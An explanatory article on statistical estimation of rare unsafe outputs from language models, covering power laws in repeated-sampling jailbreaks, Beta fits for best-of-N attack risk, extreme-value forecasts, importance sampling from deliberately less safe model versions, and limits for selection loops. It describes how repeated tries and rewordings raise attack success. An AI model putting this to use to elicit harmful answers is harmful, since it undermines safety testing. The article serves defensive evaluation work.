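If a prompt has probability $p$ of producing an unsafe output on each try, the chance that $k$ independent tries all stay safe is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$. But researchers who repeated harmful prompts thousands of times found that the average of this chance over many prompts falls much more slowly, as a power of $k$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

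The simplest case is a set of prompts whose risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of prompts with no unsafe answer after $k$ tries is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99. If every prompt had a 50% risk instead, only 0.2% would remain after nine tries. The spread slows the decline because the riskiest prompts fail first. The longer the test runs, the more the average depends on prompts with risks close to zero.

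Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let $p$ be the probability that a single answer to a prompt is unsafe. If the density of prompts near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the share of prompts with no unsafe answer in $k$ samples falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$ for large $k$. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average across prompts implies that the density has this form near zero.

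They tested the explanation on earlier data from 159 harmful prompts, including results for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models from 2024. Each prompt followed its own exponential curve, and the average across prompts followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B. That model gave a harmful answer to every prompt within the limit on tries, so it had no prompts with risks near zero, and its average fell faster than any power law.

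If some prompts in the set have no risk, the theorem doesn't apply and the curve levels off, as in the second column of the table. A power law that fits the first 1,000 tries can't rule this out, so it doesn't prove that every prompt will eventually fail.

### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

If the spread of risks determines the curve, an operator can estimate the spread from a few tries and calculate the rest of the curve. But a prompt with no unsafe answers in 100 tries could have a risk of zero, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution that places the right share of prompts in the range too low to measure, rather than guessing the risk of each one. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent $b$ with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve. They used the fit only to estimate the exponent. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling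 in Large Language Models* (2025) extends it to predict success rates at much larger numbers of tries.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same idea to safety. In their title, "best-of-N" means that someone repeats a request up to $N$ times and succeeds if any answer is harmful. It doesn't refer to a loop that returns its top-scored candidate. Their method has three steps:

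1. Run each prompt $n$ times and count the unsafe answers.
2. Find the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The last column of the table uses $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 19.9$.
3. Take the share of prompts $S_n$ that produced an unsafe answer within $n$ tries, and predict the share for $N$ tries:

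$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 60% of prompts have failed after 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 80%. The share of failed prompts grows faster when $\alpha$ is larger. The formula predicts that 95% of prompts will have failed after about 102,000 tries if $\alpha$ is 0.3, but after 3,200 if it is 0.6. The paper reverses this relationship at one point, saying that risk grows rapidly when $\alpha$ is small.

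Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful prompts, in 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. With 100 tries per prompt, its predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each prompt's observed rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method underestimates the risk because it assumes that a prompt with no unsafe outputs in 100 tries will never produce one. The new method's largest average error for any combination was about 6 points, also an underestimate.

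These results cover a tenfold extrapolation on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The fit worked reasonably well with fewer prompts, with the average error rising from 1.7 points with all 159 prompts to 2.9 with 40. But the method predicts the results of more tries on prompts from the same source, and a deployed system also receives prompts that no tester has thought of.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

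*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely the worst prompt is to produce an unwanted behaviour when a model receives many more prompts than its testers tried. The paper calls this likelihood the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually pass a test that samples one answer, but the 1% still indicates how close the model is to failing.

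The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each prompt in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
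4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the worst in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose that the worst 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-4}$, and the worst 0.1% of at least $10^{-3}$. The magnitude of the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as prompts become ten times rarer. The straight line means that it shrinks by another quarter of its current value with each further tenfold drop in frequency. The forecast is therefore $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

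Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most forecasts (72%) were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 100 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

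They also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, when no prompt in the test has reached it. These forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output when each prompt gets one answer were off by a factor of about 20 on average. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous, because small risks add up over hundreds of thousands of prompts.

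Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which researchers can calculate without generating answers. But a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but so few answers can reveal only fairly large probabilities, and an answer that contains a keyword isn't necessarily harmful.

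The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked forecasts at that scale against real outcomes. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, an operator should at least repeat the fit on different halves of the test set and see how much the forecasts differ.

### Sampling from a less safe model

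The forecasts need good elicitation probabilities, and the rarest ones take too many samples to measure directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling. They draw answers from a less safe version of the model, where harmful ones are common, and then correct for the difference:

1. Create several less safe versions by changing the model's internal activations as it writes.
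2. Keep these versions close to the original, either by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token or by switching back to the original after a certain number of tokens.
3. Try the versions on about a tenth of the prompts and choose the one that should give the most stable estimates.
4. Draw $k$ answers $x_i$ to each prompt from this version and have a judge label them.
5. Give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model, $p(x_i)$, divided by its probability under the less safe one, $q(x_i)$. Add up the weights and divide by $k$.

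Suppose the less safe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each of these answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. A sample of 500 answers from the less safe version will contain about 100 harmful ones. Weighting each by 1/2,000 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful one.

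Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, it generally matched estimates based on 10,000 ordinary answers per request. The ordinary answers also showed that checking only one answer per request can miss harmful ones. The judge marked Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer as harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but it marked at least one of the 10,000 answers as harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, a newer model, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of the increase may be judge error, since checking more answers gives the judge more chances to mark a harmless one as harmful.

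The comparison can't confirm the accuracy of the lowest estimates. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 risk, 10,000 samples will contain about one harmful answer, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. The researchers also left out requests with no harmful answers in the reference sample. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too low to check with any feasible number of ordinary samples.

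Importance sampling can fail unnoticed if the less safe model produces some kind of harmful answer much more rarely than the original model does. Suppose the original produces such an answer once in 10,000 tries and the less safe model once in a million. A sample of 500 answers from the less safe model will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will be too low. If one does appear, it has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate by 20 percentage points. The average over many tests would be correct, but an operator usually runs only one.

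Long answers make the weights less stable, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If one model gives every token a 5% higher probability than the other, their probabilities for a 200-token answer differ by a factor of about 17,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the method of Angell and colleagues also needs some examples of the harmful behaviour to build and tune the less safe model, and these are hard to get when the behaviour is very rare.

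Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to make the event more likely, using a signal that rises as the text gets closer to the event. During training, they monitor how evenly the weights are spread across answers and pull the copy back towards the original when a few answers start to dominate. For one set of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, with training included. On GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for events this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

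Those tests used GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. The events included particular tokens appearing in the output, whose probabilities the researchers could verify independently. The tests did not cover harmful behaviour by a current agent. To estimate the rate of such behaviour, an operator would need a training signal that rises before any harm appears, and a poor signal could train the copy to produce only one of several kinds of failure.

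Wang and colleagues use subset simulation, which civil engineers developed to estimate how often structures fail. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. The software scores each case by how close it is to failure, keeps the top tenth, generates new cases that score at least as high, and repeats. Five steps reach a probability of 1 in 100,000 with about 100,000 samples, while direct sampling would need ten million. In a test on jailbreaks, where attackers made up at least one in 1,000 users, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the test can't show that the method is accurate to within a few per cent.

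### What breaks the estimates

All these estimates assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Suppose an operator has shown that the unsafe rate is below 1 in 100,000, and then one request in 1,000 becomes a new attack that succeeds 5% of the time. The new requests alone raise the rate to 5 in 100,000. Small changes in wording can also raise the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated risk rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording.

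They also used estimates for 30% of the reworded prompts to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But they split the prompts at random, so most requests probably had reworded versions in both groups. This is easier than predicting the risk of requests on new subjects.

Correlated trials make a test with no failures look like stronger evidence than it is. If 300,000 test prompts come from 3,000 templates with 100 variants each, and all the variants of a template behave alike, the test contains only 3,000 independent trials. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, instead of 1 in 100,000. The fitted curve assumes that the risk stays the same across repeated tries on one prompt, so it will underestimate the success of someone who learns from each reply.

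A model update invalidates all the estimates, because the new model may fail on different prompts. Changing the temperature, the checker or the number of candidates can also invalidate them. Rerunning the riskiest known prompts is a quick first check, since a rise in their elicitation probabilities is easier to detect than a change in an overall rate of 1 in 100,000. Even if those prompts have become safer, the operator still has to search for new risky ones. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, so that the forecast can use recent traffic.

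No statistical method can reliably extrapolate to a kind of failure that never influenced the data. This is also why predictions from checker votes are unreliable at extremely low rates. When developers compare methods, they should decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score with an adjustable penalty for underestimation. The score stays finite even if a method wrongly estimates a probability of zero.

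### From the generator's rate to the loop's rate

No one appears to have tested the Beta fit, extreme-value forecasts or importance sampling on the output of a full loop that redraws, ranks or revises answers. The published tests of harmful behaviour mostly measure single answers from one model, and Angell and colleagues leave reasoning models and multi-turn conversations to future work.

Selection can greatly change a rare risk. Best-of-n can make an answer up to $n$ times as common, so an unsafe rate of one in a million for single draws could rise to 1 in 3,900 with best-of-256. In a redraw loop, the unsafe share of released answers is at most the generator's unsafe rate divided by the chance that a draw is released. This limit is about 1.1 times the generator's rate if the checker releases 90% of draws on a prompt, and 50 times if it releases only 2%. Critique-and-revise and agent loops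 have no such limit, because their attempts aren't independent.

The safest approach is to treat one complete run of the loop as one trial. The rule of three and the Beta fit then work as before, because they need only a safe or unsafe label for each output. This requires a lot of sampling, since 300,000 trials of best-of-16 use 4.8 million candidates. Extreme-value forecasts can also use repeated runs of the loop, but the operator can't take the shortcut of calculating the probability of a fixed sentence, because the generator's probability of producing a sentence differs from the loop's.

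Importance sampling needs more adaptation, because an operator usually can't calculate the probability that a whole loop will return a particular text. For best-of-n, there is a way around this. All $n$ candidates come from the same model, so each is equally likely to be the unsafe winner. The operator can draw only the first candidate from the less safe model $q$ and the others from the ordinary generator $p$, then run the usual selection. The unsafe rate of the loop is

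$$n \times \text{average of}\;\frac{p(x_1)}{q(x_1)}\,w_1$$

where $x_1$ is the first candidate and $w_1$ is 1 if it is unsafe and wins, and 0 otherwise. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary candidates is unsafe and such a candidate beats 15 ordinary ones 30% of the time, the rate for best-of-16 is about 1 in 2,100. This calculation includes the reward model's preferences, which an estimate for the generator alone would miss. An operator should first check it at a rate high enough to measure by ordinary sampling.

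A staged release can supply more trials than a laboratory test. If a service with a million requests a day sends 1% of them to a new loop, it collects 300,000 trials in a month, with real prompts and the real settings. But reviewers still have to find the unsafe outputs, and each one they find has already reached a user. For the most severe harms, the operator needs safeguards that don't depend on first observing a failure.
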